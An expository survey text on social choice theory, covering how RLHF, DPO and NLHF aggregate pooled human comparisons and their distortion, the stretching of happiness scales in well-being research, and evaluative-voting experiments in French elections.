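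The paper gives two reasons to expect strong steps to come early in real elections. People tend to divide options into a few good ones and many bad ones, and they learn more about the options they like. Both reasons are plausible, but the paper has no ballots to test them on. It does show that if a share β of voters have their first strong step later than the rule allows, a guarantee of D rises by at most β(1 + D)/(1 − β). The paper describes this as a slight loss when β is small, but the gain over 3 was also small. If D is 2.5, the guarantee can rise to 2.89 when a tenth of voters are exceptions and to 3 when an eighth are.

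The problem remains even when all people and options lie on a single line, such as from left to right in politics. For α = 1/2 and ten options, the lower bound is 2.77. With only two options, it is 2, and Abbaszadeh and colleagues propose a rule that seems to achieve it. They could not prove this, but they checked every way of dividing 1,000 voters among the four possible ballots.

#### The price of ignoring the marks

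Marks can be valuable in a particular election even if they barely improve the guarantee over all elections. Suppose voter 1 marks a strong preference for a, and voter 2 prefers b but doesn't mark the preference as strong. With α = 1/2, the social cost of picking a is at most 1.4 times the minimum, while the social cost of picking b can be 3 times the minimum. A rule that ignores the marks treats this election the same as one in which voter 2 has the strong preference instead, so whichever option it picks may be the wrong one.

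Abbaszadeh and colleagues measure how much the marks help by dividing the distortion of the best choice without them by the distortion of the best choice with them, in the worst election. For α = 1/2 and two options, this ratio is at least 2.14 if marks are mandatory and 1.5 if they are voluntary. With ten options, it is at least 2.8 in both cases. So a group that lets people mark strong preferences has good reason to use the marks, even though it can't guarantee a distortion below 3 if they are voluntary.

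The calculation also assumes that everyone uses the same α. If Ann marks a step when the next option is twice as far away, but Cat marks one only when it is five times as far, a rule that gives their marks the same weight will underestimate the strength of Cat's preferences.

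## What pooled comparisons tell an AI system about a population

Developers who train chatbots on people's judgements mostly ask them which of two responses is better. They pool the answers of many people, usually without keeping track of who gave which. Each answer is ordinal, but the usual training method turns the pool into a numerical score for every response. The distances between scores come from how often people choose one response over another.

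### From comparisons to a trained model

The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe its usual three-step form in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

1. A language model writes two responses to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers repeat this with many prompts and many people.
2. They fit a reward model, which gives each response a number r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that someone picks A over B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). The fit selects the rewards that make the observed choices most likely.
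3. They train the language model to give responses with high rewards, while a penalty keeps it close to a reference model, usually the same model before this step.

The penalty is a number λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's. The best solution multiplies the old probability of each response by e^(r/λ), where r is the response's reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. When λ is small, a tiny difference in reward has a large effect. If the old model gives A and B equal probability and A's reward is 0.055 higher, then at λ = 0.01 the new model gives A 99.6 per cent of the time.

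Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The formula for the best solution can also be used to calculate the rewards that a model's probabilities imply, so developers can adjust the language model until its implied rewards fit the comparisons.

### The hidden unit

The fitted gap between A and B is the natural logarithm of the odds that a person picks A over B. Someone who picks A 73 per cent of the time has odds of about 2.7 to 1, which gives a gap of about 1. At 88 per cent the gap is about 2. The gap is large when the person rarely picks B.

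Suppose a person picks A over B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B)))), where u is the person's utility and β is higher when their choices are less noisy. Only the product of β and the utility gap can be inferred from choice frequencies, so a person with a gap of 0.4 and β = 5 chooses like one with a gap of 2 and β = 1. Fitting one reward to everybody treats equal frequencies as equal gaps, and so assumes unit comparability.

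Suppose Ann prefers A by 0.4 and Ben prefers B by 0.4 on a scale common to both, so the options have equal total utility. If β is 5 for Ann and 1 for Ben, Ann picks A 88 per cent of the time, but Ben picks B only 60 per cent of the time. A therefore wins 64 per cent of their pooled comparisons. Ben's preference counts for less because his choices are noisier. He may be tired or read quickly.

The pool can also go wrong when everyone has the same β. Here it is 5 for all users.

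| | Share of users | Utility of A minus utility of B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | 0.2 | 73.1% |
| Minority | 30% | −1 | 0.7% |
| Everyone | 100% | −0.16 | 51.4% |

A wins about 51.4 per cent of comparisons, so its reward is 0.055 higher than B's. Yet B's average utility is 0.16 higher than A's. The minority already picks B almost every time, so a stronger preference would barely change its choices. Even if the minority cared ten times as much, A would still win 51.2 per cent of comparisons.

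If every user had the average gap of −0.16, A would win only 31 per cent of comparisons. Disagreement among users accounts for the rest of A's wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes the discrepancy as a variance term that depends on how widely preferences are spread.

Noisier choices would help here. With β = 1, A wins 46.6 per cent of comparisons, so B correctly gets the higher reward. Above a β of about 4.5, A gets the higher reward, and without any noise it would win 70 per cent of comparisons, as in a majority vote. Noise helps because people make more mistakes when they care less, so the rate of mistakes indicates how strong their preferences are.

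### Borda scores from a Bradley–Terry fit

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that pooled Bradley–Terry fitting ranks three or more responses by their Borda scores, meaning the average share of comparisons each wins against the others. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any number. Halpern and colleagues trace the main equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and give a short proof.

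1. At the best fit, a small change in one response's reward brings no improvement. This requires the fitted chance that the response beats a randomly drawn rival to equal the share it actually wins, which is its Borda score.
2. For any response, that fitted chance rises with its reward. A response therefore has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

For Ann, Ben and Cat, error-free rankings give every option a Borda score of 50 per cent, but noisy choices break the tie. The table uses the original utilities divided by 10, with β = 5.

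| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Borda score | 47.1% | 59.1% | 43.8% |
| Total utility if Cat's gaps are four times as large | 3.4 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Borda score in that case | 48.1% | 55.6% | 46.3% |

With the original utilities, the pooled comparisons recover the utilitarian order, which rankings could not do. In the last two rows, z has the largest total but the lowest Borda score, because Cat's choices were already nearly certain.

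Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fit does order options by average utility if, roughly, people's deviations from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for each. This condition fails when an option matters a great deal to a few people and very little to the rest. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which helps the majority slightly but may leave poorer students without a way to pay for college.

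A model fitted to pooled comparisons can provably rank two options wrongly even if, for every pair, most answers favour the option with higher average utility. As under any Borda rule, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences.

The same pooling occurs when people judge by different criteria. In one public dataset, some raters chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4 per cent of cases. One trained on the harmlessness data did so in 3.7 per cent, and one trained on both did so in 25.1 per cent.

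They don't conclude that average utility is always the better guide. They warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Borda scores give extreme utilities less weight.

### What anonymous answers cannot identify

No method of fitting the data can recover average utility in the two-group example, because a population in which everybody prefers A by 0.011 also gives A 51.4 per cent of comparisons, and in that population average utility favours A. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a broad class of models of how people choose, no method can learn the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons. The exception, identified by Halpern and colleagues, is when the probability of choosing an option rises linearly with its advantage in utility, because the pooled probability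 then depends only on the average advantage.

Two answers from the same person provide more information than one. Suppose each user compares A and B twice, with independent errors. A user's two answers agree about 50 per cent of the time if all users prefer A by 0.011, but 72 per cent of the time in the divided population. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much people disagree, then approximately correct DPO for that disagreement.

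Strengths of preference can be added up exactly if every type of user judges every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that everyone picks A rather than everyone picking B are e raised to β times the sum of the users' preferences for A over B, with preferences for B counted as negative. Suppose seven of ten users prefer A by 0.2 and three prefer B by 1. The sum is −1.6, so at β = 5 a unanimous vote for B is about 3,000 times as likely as one for A, but it still occurs only about once in 10,000 rounds. Shirali and colleagues show that, with more than three types, any loss function that trains the model directly and leads to the right answer must discard all the comparisons on which users disagree. They suggest fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the rewards, which uses all the data but takes more training and still requires the rewards to be in a common unit.

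#### Which responses enter the comparisons

A response's Borda score also depends on how often it is compared with each of the other responses. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, there are two equally large types of user. One type values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value, 5. It also has the highest Borda score when the third response makes up 2 per cent of the sampled responses and the other two make up equal shares of the rest. When the third response's share rises to 4 per cent, the first response has the highest Borda score.

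A test for the same effect used estimated rewards for the possible answers to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top answer in 136. In half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23 per cent of the sampling probability was enough. These results were calculated from a model of the survey answers, because the respondents were not asked to compare the answers in pairs.

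Language models make this worse because they often produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives a response less weight if many others are similar to it. Developers then have to decide when two responses count as similar.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with distortion, the same worst-case ratio that earlier work applied to rankings. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. Users differ in these utilities but share one noise parameter β, and they compare randomly drawn pairs of responses. Distortion compares the average utility of the trained policy, a set of probabilities for giving each response, with that of the best possible policy. They assume unlimited comparisons, so more data can't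 reduce the distortion.

#### The unavoidable part

If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 unless β is small. A population with two blocs shows why. Let β = 5, and let one special response be worth 1 to 2.47 per cent of users, who value all others at 0. The remaining users value the special response at 0 and every other at 0.01.

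The minority almost always picks the special response, and the majority rejects it slightly more often than not. These effects cancel out, so every pair splits evenly and the data don't show which response is special. A method can only guess, and with many responses it will rarely guess correctly. The special response has an average utility of 0.0247, compared with 0.0098 for the others, a ratio of 2.53.

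If each user makes several comparisons, the same bound holds for every method that rarely picks a response that loses to all the others. These methods include RLHF and Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF.

#### Why a lottery does better

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) treats training as a game between two policies instead of reducing the comparisons to one reward. Each policy produces a response, and the policy whose response users prefer wins. The solution is a policy that no other can beat more than half the time. Without a reference model, this solution is a maximal lottery, the best strategy in the rock-paper-scissors game between options described in the last section.

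Gölz and colleagues prove that this lottery achieves the lowest possible distortion. Let U be average utility. At β = 5, the share of users who pick x over y satisfies

share − 1/2 ≤ 1.25 × U(x) − 0.493 × U(y).

The steepest slope of the choice curve is 1.25, and its average slope between utility gaps of 0 and 1 is 0.493. The lottery wins at least half its comparisons with the best response, so 1.25 times the lottery's utility must be at least 0.493 times the best response's. The best response's utility is therefore at most 2.53 times the lottery's, which matches the lower bound on this ratio.

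The Borda rule compares each response with a typical rival instead of with the best one, so the corresponding proof has to use such an inequality twice. Gölz and colleagues could show only that the distortion of Borda, and of RLHF without a reference model, grows at least as fast as β and at most as fast as β². In February 2026, *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* lowered the upper bound to twice the unavoidable minimum.

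| β | Chance of picking a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Unavoidable distortion | Guarantee of the Borda rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

If a user makes this mistake 1 per cent of the time, β is about 4.6 and the guarantee for NLHF is about 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues call quite reasonable. All of these figures depend on people sharing the same noise parameter and the same range from 0 to 1. If people differ in either, the average that the methods approximate may not be the one a utilitarian wants.

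### When the model has to stay near its starting point

The penalty in the third step of RLHF can make the loss much larger. Gölz and colleagues show this with three responses. The numbers below come from their construction, adapted to β = 5.

| | Utility for 97% of users | Utility for 3% of users | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |

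Suppose c appears in the comparison data 150 times as often as a or b. Then a and b are mostly compared with c, and both nearly always lose, but b wins 3.6 per cent of the time and a only 3.2 per cent. The fit therefore gives b a higher reward than a, although users prefer a to b in 71 per cent of direct comparisons.

The error does no harm if the trained model can choose c. But suppose the reference model almost never produces c and produces a and b equally often. Moving much probability to c would take the trained model too far from the reference model, so in practice it has to choose between a and b. RLHF picks b, whose average utility is less than a sixth of a's. NLHF compares a and b directly and picks a.

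At β = 10, a similar example loses a factor of 500. In general, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, while NLHF's stays at the unavoidable minimum for any reference model. If the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no limit. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis, so it has the same distortion.

These examples need a large mismatch between the responses people compared and those the reference model produces. In the example with a factor of 500, c has to appear about 21,000 times as often as a or b. Developers can avoid this mismatch by drawing the comparisons from the reference model itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in that case. One of them, Nika Haghtalab, has since written a paper with Kazusato Oko and others, cited in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), whose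 title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential result shows a danger of mismatched data, but it doesn't show that chatbots in use have lost this much.

### Noisy rankings and chatbot leaderboards

When rankings contain no errors, plurality has the lowest distortion among rules that don't use chance, while the Borda rule's distortion has no upper limit. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Hamidreza Alipour and Mohak Goyal find the reverse for noisy rankings. They assume that people fill their rankings from the top, and that each remaining option's chance of taking the next place is proportional to e^(βu).

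| Rule | Distortion with noisy rankings of m options |
|---|---|
| Borda | About β at most, for any m |
| Copeland, which counts the majority contests an option wins | About β at most, for any m |
| Plurality | At least about half of m or of e^β, whichever is smaller |
| Plurality Veto | At least (β ln m)/6 |
| A random voter's favourite | Grows in proportion to m |

The earlier four-option example helps explain the change. Option d won under the Borda rule by coming second in every ranking, although it might have been worth nothing to anyone. If people order worthless options at random, a worthless d will not keep coming second. A consistently high position is then evidence of real utility, but plurality ignores every position below first.

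The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see responses from two unnamed language models and pick the better one. The site fits a single Bradley–Terry model to all the choices and ranks the language models by the result. Gölz and colleagues point out that users have different tasks and tastes, so the leaderboard is in effect a Borda ranking. In the worst case, another model on the list could give users about β times the winner's average utility.

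That limit assumes that the two models in each pair are drawn independently. Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, and the gap has no limit for some correlated ways of drawing pairs. The result shows that a ranking could be wrong, but Gölz and colleagues don't claim to have found a real leaderboard that misplaces a model. They ask whether maximal lotteries or the Copeland rule would be more reliable.

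### Judging the methods by ordinal axioms

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), who don't take average utility as the goal, argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that social choice theory should help developers decide whom to ask, what kind of feedback to collect and how to combine it. Developers make these decisions before applying any formula. In the college example, asking more low-income students might matter more than improving the fit.

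Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, work out what this approach implies for reward models. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model makes sense if people are imperfect judges of one underlying truth. They argue that when people have different values, it may be better to ask which axioms a method satisfies, as Arrow did, and they focus on two axioms.

- Pareto optimality: the rewards must respect unanimous preferences, as in Arrow's theorem.
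- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce it, the rewards must follow it.

The Borda rule satisfies the first axiom, so an unrestricted fit does too. But a real reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from features of the responses. Ge and colleagues prove that when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, Bradley–Terry fitting and a large family of similar methods violate both axioms for some populations.

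An example with two features shows how unanimity can fail. Sixty per cent of users give formality a weight of 1 and detail a weight of 3. The others give formality a weight of −3 and detail a weight of 1. Every user ranks the responses without error.

| Response | Formality | Detail | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | −5 | 0.607 |
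| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 4.02 | −1.96 | 0.317 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers response 3 to response 2, yet response 2 gets the higher reward. Most comparisons involve response 1 or response 4, and nearly evenly spaced rewards fit those comparisons best. Formality alone produces that spacing, so it gets a weight of about 0.29, while detail gets only 0.03. The unanimous preference for slightly more detail affects the total loss too little to change this.

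Ge and colleagues propose a rule, Leximax Copeland subject to PO, that satisfies both axioms. It builds on the Copeland rule and considers only rankings that respect unanimous preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the negative result to richer reward models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) relaxes the linear model and examines the trade-offs of imposing the axioms.

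A utilitarian would also object to the failure of unanimity, since a response that everyone prefers has the higher average utility. But in the example with 70 and 30 per cent, an ordinal critic accepts ranking A above B because majority consistency requires it, while a utilitarian regards that ranking as an error.

The ordinal view has the advantage of needing no common noise parameter or common scale. In a dispute over values, someone may also think each person should count once, however strongly they feel. In the college example, however, a majority's mild annoyance outweighs a minority's chance to pay for college, and an axiom based only on majorities can't distinguish this from a case where both sides have equally much to lose. To tell the two cases apart, developers need information about strength of preference that single anonymous choices don't provide. One candidate is how long people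 take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate average preference, though it too assumes in effect that everyone has the same noise parameter.

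## What surveys and voting experiments show about reported strength of preference

A group that wants to know how strong people's preferences are could ask them for numbers. Governments and firms already ask people to rate their satisfaction with their lives, homes or jobs, often on a scale from 0 to 10. These questions are about a person's own situation rather than a choice among options, but they raise the same two problems. Equal steps on the scale may not match equal differences in how the person feels, and Ann's 7 may not mean the same as Ben's.

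### Stretching the scale

In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) study questions with a few ordered answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". They argue that such answers can almost never show which of two groups is happier on average unless we assume something about how happiness is distributed.

Researchers often assume a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and choose a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each group to fit the answers. But if h is a person's happiness on this scale, e^(ch) fits the answers equally well for any positive c, because it keeps everyone in the same order. It stretches the top of the scale, so that differences among the happiest people count for more. A group's average is then e^(cμ + c²σ²/2). If group 1 has the higher mean and group 2 the larger spread, group 2 comes out ahead when c is greater than

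2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²).

If group 1 has the larger spread, stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the order instead. The order stays the same under both kinds of stretching only when the spreads are exactly equal.

In a companion paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2018) apply this to nine well-known findings. One comes from Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered randomly chosen families in public housing a voucher to move to a low-poverty area. In the table, happiness is 0 at the border between the lowest two answers and 1 at the border between the highest two.

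| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 28.8% | 47.0% | 24.2% | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Families who moved | 17.4% | 56.4% | 26.2% | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The control group has the higher average when c is above 1.33. At that value, each further unit of happiness counts 3.8 times as much as the one before. Bond and Lang don't consider this extreme, because the control group's mean would be at the 70th percentile of its distribution, while in the United States mean income is at the 74th percentile and mean wealth at the 80th. Most families may have gained from moving while a few lost a neighbourhood where they had been extremely happy.

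However, no choice of numbers for the three answers can produce this reversal, because the families who moved gave the lowest answer less often and the highest answer more often. The reversal depends on how happy the "very happy" people in each group were, which the survey didn't measure. A question with more answer options could test this.

Some of the other findings are harder to reverse.

| Finding, assuming normal distributions | Part of the scale to stretch | Skewness needed to reverse the finding |
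|---|---|---|
| Married men are happier than single men | Top | Less than that of US incomes |
| Married women are happier than single women | Bottom | Extreme, with the married women's mean in the lowest 0.1% |
| Married people living with children are less happy than those without | Bottom | About that of US wealth, in the other direction |
| People are less happy when disabled | Top | Much more than that of US wealth |
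| American women's happiness fell relative to men's between 1972 and 2006 | Bottom | Much more than that of US incomes |

Bond and Lang tried only one family of stretches, so milder ones of another shape might also reverse these findings.

The happiness ranking of 59 countries changes even more. Stretching the top of the scale until happiness is as skewed as American wealth makes Nigeria the happiest country, and stretching the bottom equally far makes it the least happy. Iraq stays in the bottom ten throughout.

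Estimated trade-offs also depend on how the happiness scale is stretched. If life satisfaction is assumed to be normally distributed, an extra percentage point of unemployment in a group of European countries lowers average life satisfaction as much as an extra 1.73 points of inflation. Modestly stretching the top of the scale makes a point of unemployment and a point of inflation equally bad. Bond and Lang note that stretching the bottom has the same effect as giving more weight to the least happy people, who are more likely to be unemployed. The choice of scale can therefore include an ethical judgement about whose losses matter most.

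### How uneven the steps are

Bond and Lang show that a reversal is possible, but not whether people use the scale unevenly enough to cause one. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025, revised June 2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur directly measure how unevenly people use it. Their index C is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers, divided by the largest value that standard deviation could have. C is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap covers the whole scale.

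An April 2026 survey asked 549 people in the United Kingdom and 578 in the United States to rate their lives from 0 to 10. They then moved a slider for each number along a line to show how far apart the numbers had been in their minds. The sliders started at random positions. People had to spend at least a minute on the task, and they first took a test of whether they could reproduce a given uneven scale.

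Among the 883 people who passed the checks, the average C was 0.17 after correcting for people who hadn't moved the sliders all the way. About 36 per cent said they had wanted equal steps, and hardly anyone had a C above 0.5. Other methods gave similar results.

| Method | C |
|---|---|
| Comparing people told to use equal steps with people given no such instruction | 0.12 |
| Asking directly how large each step is | 0.12 |
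| Comparing people's ratings of their own height with their actual height | 0.14 |
| Comparing people's ratings of their own weight with their actual weight | 0.17 to 0.24 |

Kaiser and Lepinteur call this unevenness mild, but it may not seem mild when expressed in steps. On a scale from 0 to 10, C is 0.17 if half of the ten steps are three times as large as the other half. Sliders left at their random starting positions would give an average C of about 0.3. However, the unevenness differed from person to person with little pattern, so some of it should cancel out in a group's average.

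To find out how much this matters, Kaiser and Lepinteur repeated the analyses in 73 economics papers on well-being, which contain 28,522 estimates of how reported well-being changes with something else, such as income or marriage. For each estimate, they looked for the smallest departure from equal steps that would reverse its sign.

- If any order-preserving stretch is allowed, about 60 per cent of the signs can be reversed.
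- If C is at most about 0.2, about 25 per cent can be.
- Among the estimates that the papers' conclusions rest on and that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, almost none can be reversed at that level of C.

The reanalysis changes only the spacing between answers, so it doesn't cover reversals of the kind in the housing experiment, which depend on differences among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Lepinteur consider that problem minor. When they measured life satisfaction both in separate steps and on a continuous scale, the estimates were nearly identical.

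The sizes of effects are less certain than their signs. In nine studies, Kaiser and Lepinteur compared the effect of unemployment with the effect of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of household income. The average ratio of the first effect to the second could range from about −2 to −5 at plausible values of C. They also analysed 1.2 million answers to a US Gallup survey. If the steps between answers are equal, a person on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. If C is 0.2, the amount could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000.

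This is the opposite of what a group needs if it wants to add up utilities. To weigh one person's loss against another's gain, the group needs the ratio between them. The sign of an effect shows only whether something makes people better or worse off, and rankings can provide much of that information.

The problem also affects research on topics other than happiness. In leading economics journals, 41 per cent of estimates in well-being research can be made to change sign by stretching the response scale, as can 56 per cent for questions about risk, 58 per cent for trust and 44 per cent for political preferences.

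### Ratings and later decisions

Researchers can also compare ratings with what people do later. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used about 700,000 observations from surveys that interview the same people every year in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia. They tested whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year predicts whether they move house, separate, change jobs or go to hospital by the next year.

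In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction rating predicted events such as moving house and changing jobs better than a set of facts about income, employment, education and family did, so people are clearly not picking numbers at random. Some of the differences were tiny. For moving house in Germany, the model with the rating explained 9.1 per cent of the variation and the model with the other facts explained 8.9 per cent. The gap was larger for changing jobs in the United Kingdom, where the figures were 4.4 and 2.0 per cent.

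The chance of leaving also fell by a similar amount with each extra point of satisfaction, though the relationship was slightly curved. This would show that the points are equally far apart in people's feelings only if the chance of leaving were a linear function of feeling. If feeling rose with the square of the rating, and the chance of leaving fell in proportion to the square root of feeling, the graph would show the same straight line.

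The results provide even less evidence about differences between people. In their main analysis, Kaiser and Oswald compare each person with that person's own average over the years. This is a good way to find out whether Ann is more likely to leave her job when her rating is unusually low for her, but it deliberately leaves out whether Ann's usual 7 is better than Ben's usual 6.

### Whether a 7 means the same for everyone

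When a question had at least four possible answers, Bond and Lang could test whether two groups set the same standard for each answer. They assumed a normal distribution, or a stretched version of one, and found that no single set of cutoffs between answers fitted both groups in any of their tests. Disabled people, for example, seemed to need less satisfaction to choose one of the highest answers. Some of what looks like adaptation to disability may therefore be a change in how people use the scale.

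The country data suggest the same. Three of the five happiest countries under the normal distribution were among the ten with the lowest border for "very happy". These tests can't fully separate a difference in standards from a difference in the shape of the distribution, so they would also fail if the normal curve described happiness badly.

A more direct method is to ask everyone to rate the same thing. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues did this in 2004 with vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whom respondents rated on the same scale they used for themselves. Chinese respondents reported more say over their government than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for how each group rated the people in the vignettes.

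Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, used calibration questions that should have the same objective answer for everyone. Among about 3,350 workers on the online platform MTurk, they found substantial differences in how people used the scales, and these differences were related to demographic characteristics. Some were specific to one aspect of well-being, while others appeared across questions. Differences in raw averages between demographic groups may therefore partly reflect how people use the scales.

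Suppose Ann rates two shared items at 4 and 8, while Ben rates them at 2 and 10. If each person's scale has equal steps, Ben's number is always twice Ann's minus 6. Ann's 7 then corresponds to Ben's 8, and one of her points is worth two of his. Calibration therefore needs only two shared items to find the a and b that private cardinal scales leave open.

This assumes that the shared items seem the same to both people and that each person rates their own life the way they rate the items. Kaiser and Lepinteur rely on the second assumption when they use height to study life satisfaction, and they cite research by Benjamin and colleagues to support it. The first assumption is easier to accept for a visible quantity than for an imaginary person's life. If a vignette describes someone who lives alone, Ann may picture freedom and Ben loneliness. Their ratings would then differ because their tastes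 differ, and correcting for this would remove a real difference between them.

### Grades in French elections

Under evaluative voting, each voter grades every candidate, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Voters have to decide what each grade means, but they don't have to describe their feelings. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2013), in *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting*, tested this method at polling stations during the first round of the French presidential election in April 2012. In three cities, 2,340 people took part after casting their official votes.

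*How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) compares the scales. Everyone filled in an approval ballot, which amounts to grading candidates 0 or 1, and a second ballot with a longer scale: 0, 1, 2 in Saint-Étienne, −1, 0, 1 in Louvigny, and 0 to 20 in Strasbourg. The table shows the ranks of the six leading candidates, after weighting to match the official national vote.

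| | Approval | 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| François Hollande | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nicolas Sarkozy | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| François Bayrou | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Marine Le Pen | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Eva Joly | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Hollande, who also won the real election, came first on every scale, but the order below him changed. In the official first round, where voters could name only one candidate, Le Pen came third and Bayrou fifth. Grades helped Bayrou, a centrist whom many voters liked moderately, and hurt Le Pen, whom some liked very much but most rejected.

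#### The effect of a minus sign

The scales 0, 1, 2 and −1, 0, 1 differ only in where zero is. Adding 1 to every grade on the second scale gives the first, and on an interval scale this shift makes no meaningful difference. But voters graded differently on the two scales, with an average grade of 0.82 on the second, after adding 1, and 0.56 on the first.

Part of the difference arises because a candidate whom a voter left blank got a 0, which is the middle grade on the −1, 0, 1 scale and the lowest on the 0, 1, 2 scale. To avoid this problem, Baujard and colleagues looked only at candidates whom the same voter had approved of on the other ballot. On the 0, 1, 2 scale, about 53 per cent of voters gave the middle grade to at least one candidate they approved of. On the −1, 0, 1 scale, 73 per cent gave all such candidates the top grade. Voters seem to have felt that a candidate they approved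 of deserved a positive number.

The effect also differed between candidates. Sarkozy's and Le Pen's scores barely changed, because voters who opposed them were willing to give them a negative grade. The score of Jacques Cheminade, a little-known candidate, more than quadrupled. Hollande's score rose much less, so Cheminade went from 13 to 45 per cent of Hollande's score. Baujard and colleagues warn that, in an extreme case, such a scale could elect somebody simply because most voters have no opinion of them.

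No simple conversion between the scales removes the difference. If the top grade on the −1, 0, 1 scale were worth 7.5 instead of 1, Le Pen would pass all the minor candidates, as she does on the 0, 1, 2 scale, but Bayrou would drop from second place to fourth.

#### The effect of a longer scale

The length of the scale mattered less. When Baujard and colleagues grouped the grades from 0 to 20 into three equal ranges, they found no clear difference from the 0, 1, 2 scale. More grades let voters express themselves more fully, but also give them more chances to make mistakes. On the long scale, 8.9 per cent of voters contradicted their own approval ballot by grading a candidate they hadn't approved of above one they had, compared with fewer than 4 per cent on the short scales.

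In *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020) studied negative grades and scale length again during the 2017 presidential election. They point out that many voters seem to like negative grades and longer scales because these let them say more. A designer who follows voters' wishes may therefore choose a scale whose labels affect the result.

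Each city in the 2012 experiment used a different scale, so some of the differences in results may come from the cities rather than the scales. The weighting corrects for how people voted officially, but not for other ways voters in Louvigny might differ from those in Saint-Étienne. People also chose whether to take part, and conservative voters took part less often.

### Why voters exaggerate

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat grade the options from 0 to 10, at first using their original utilities. As under relative utilitarianism, Ann can make her favourite win by grading her middle option below its true utility, and the others can respond.

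| | x | y | z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 16 | 22 | 13 | y |
| Ann lowers her grade for y from 9 to 0 | 16 | 13 | 13 | x |
| Ben also raises his grade for z from 2 to 10 | 16 | 13 | 21 | z |

Ben likes x least and already gives y a 10, so his best response to Ann's lie is to raise his score for z. Then z wins, though it has the lowest total when both score honestly and is the option Ann likes least.

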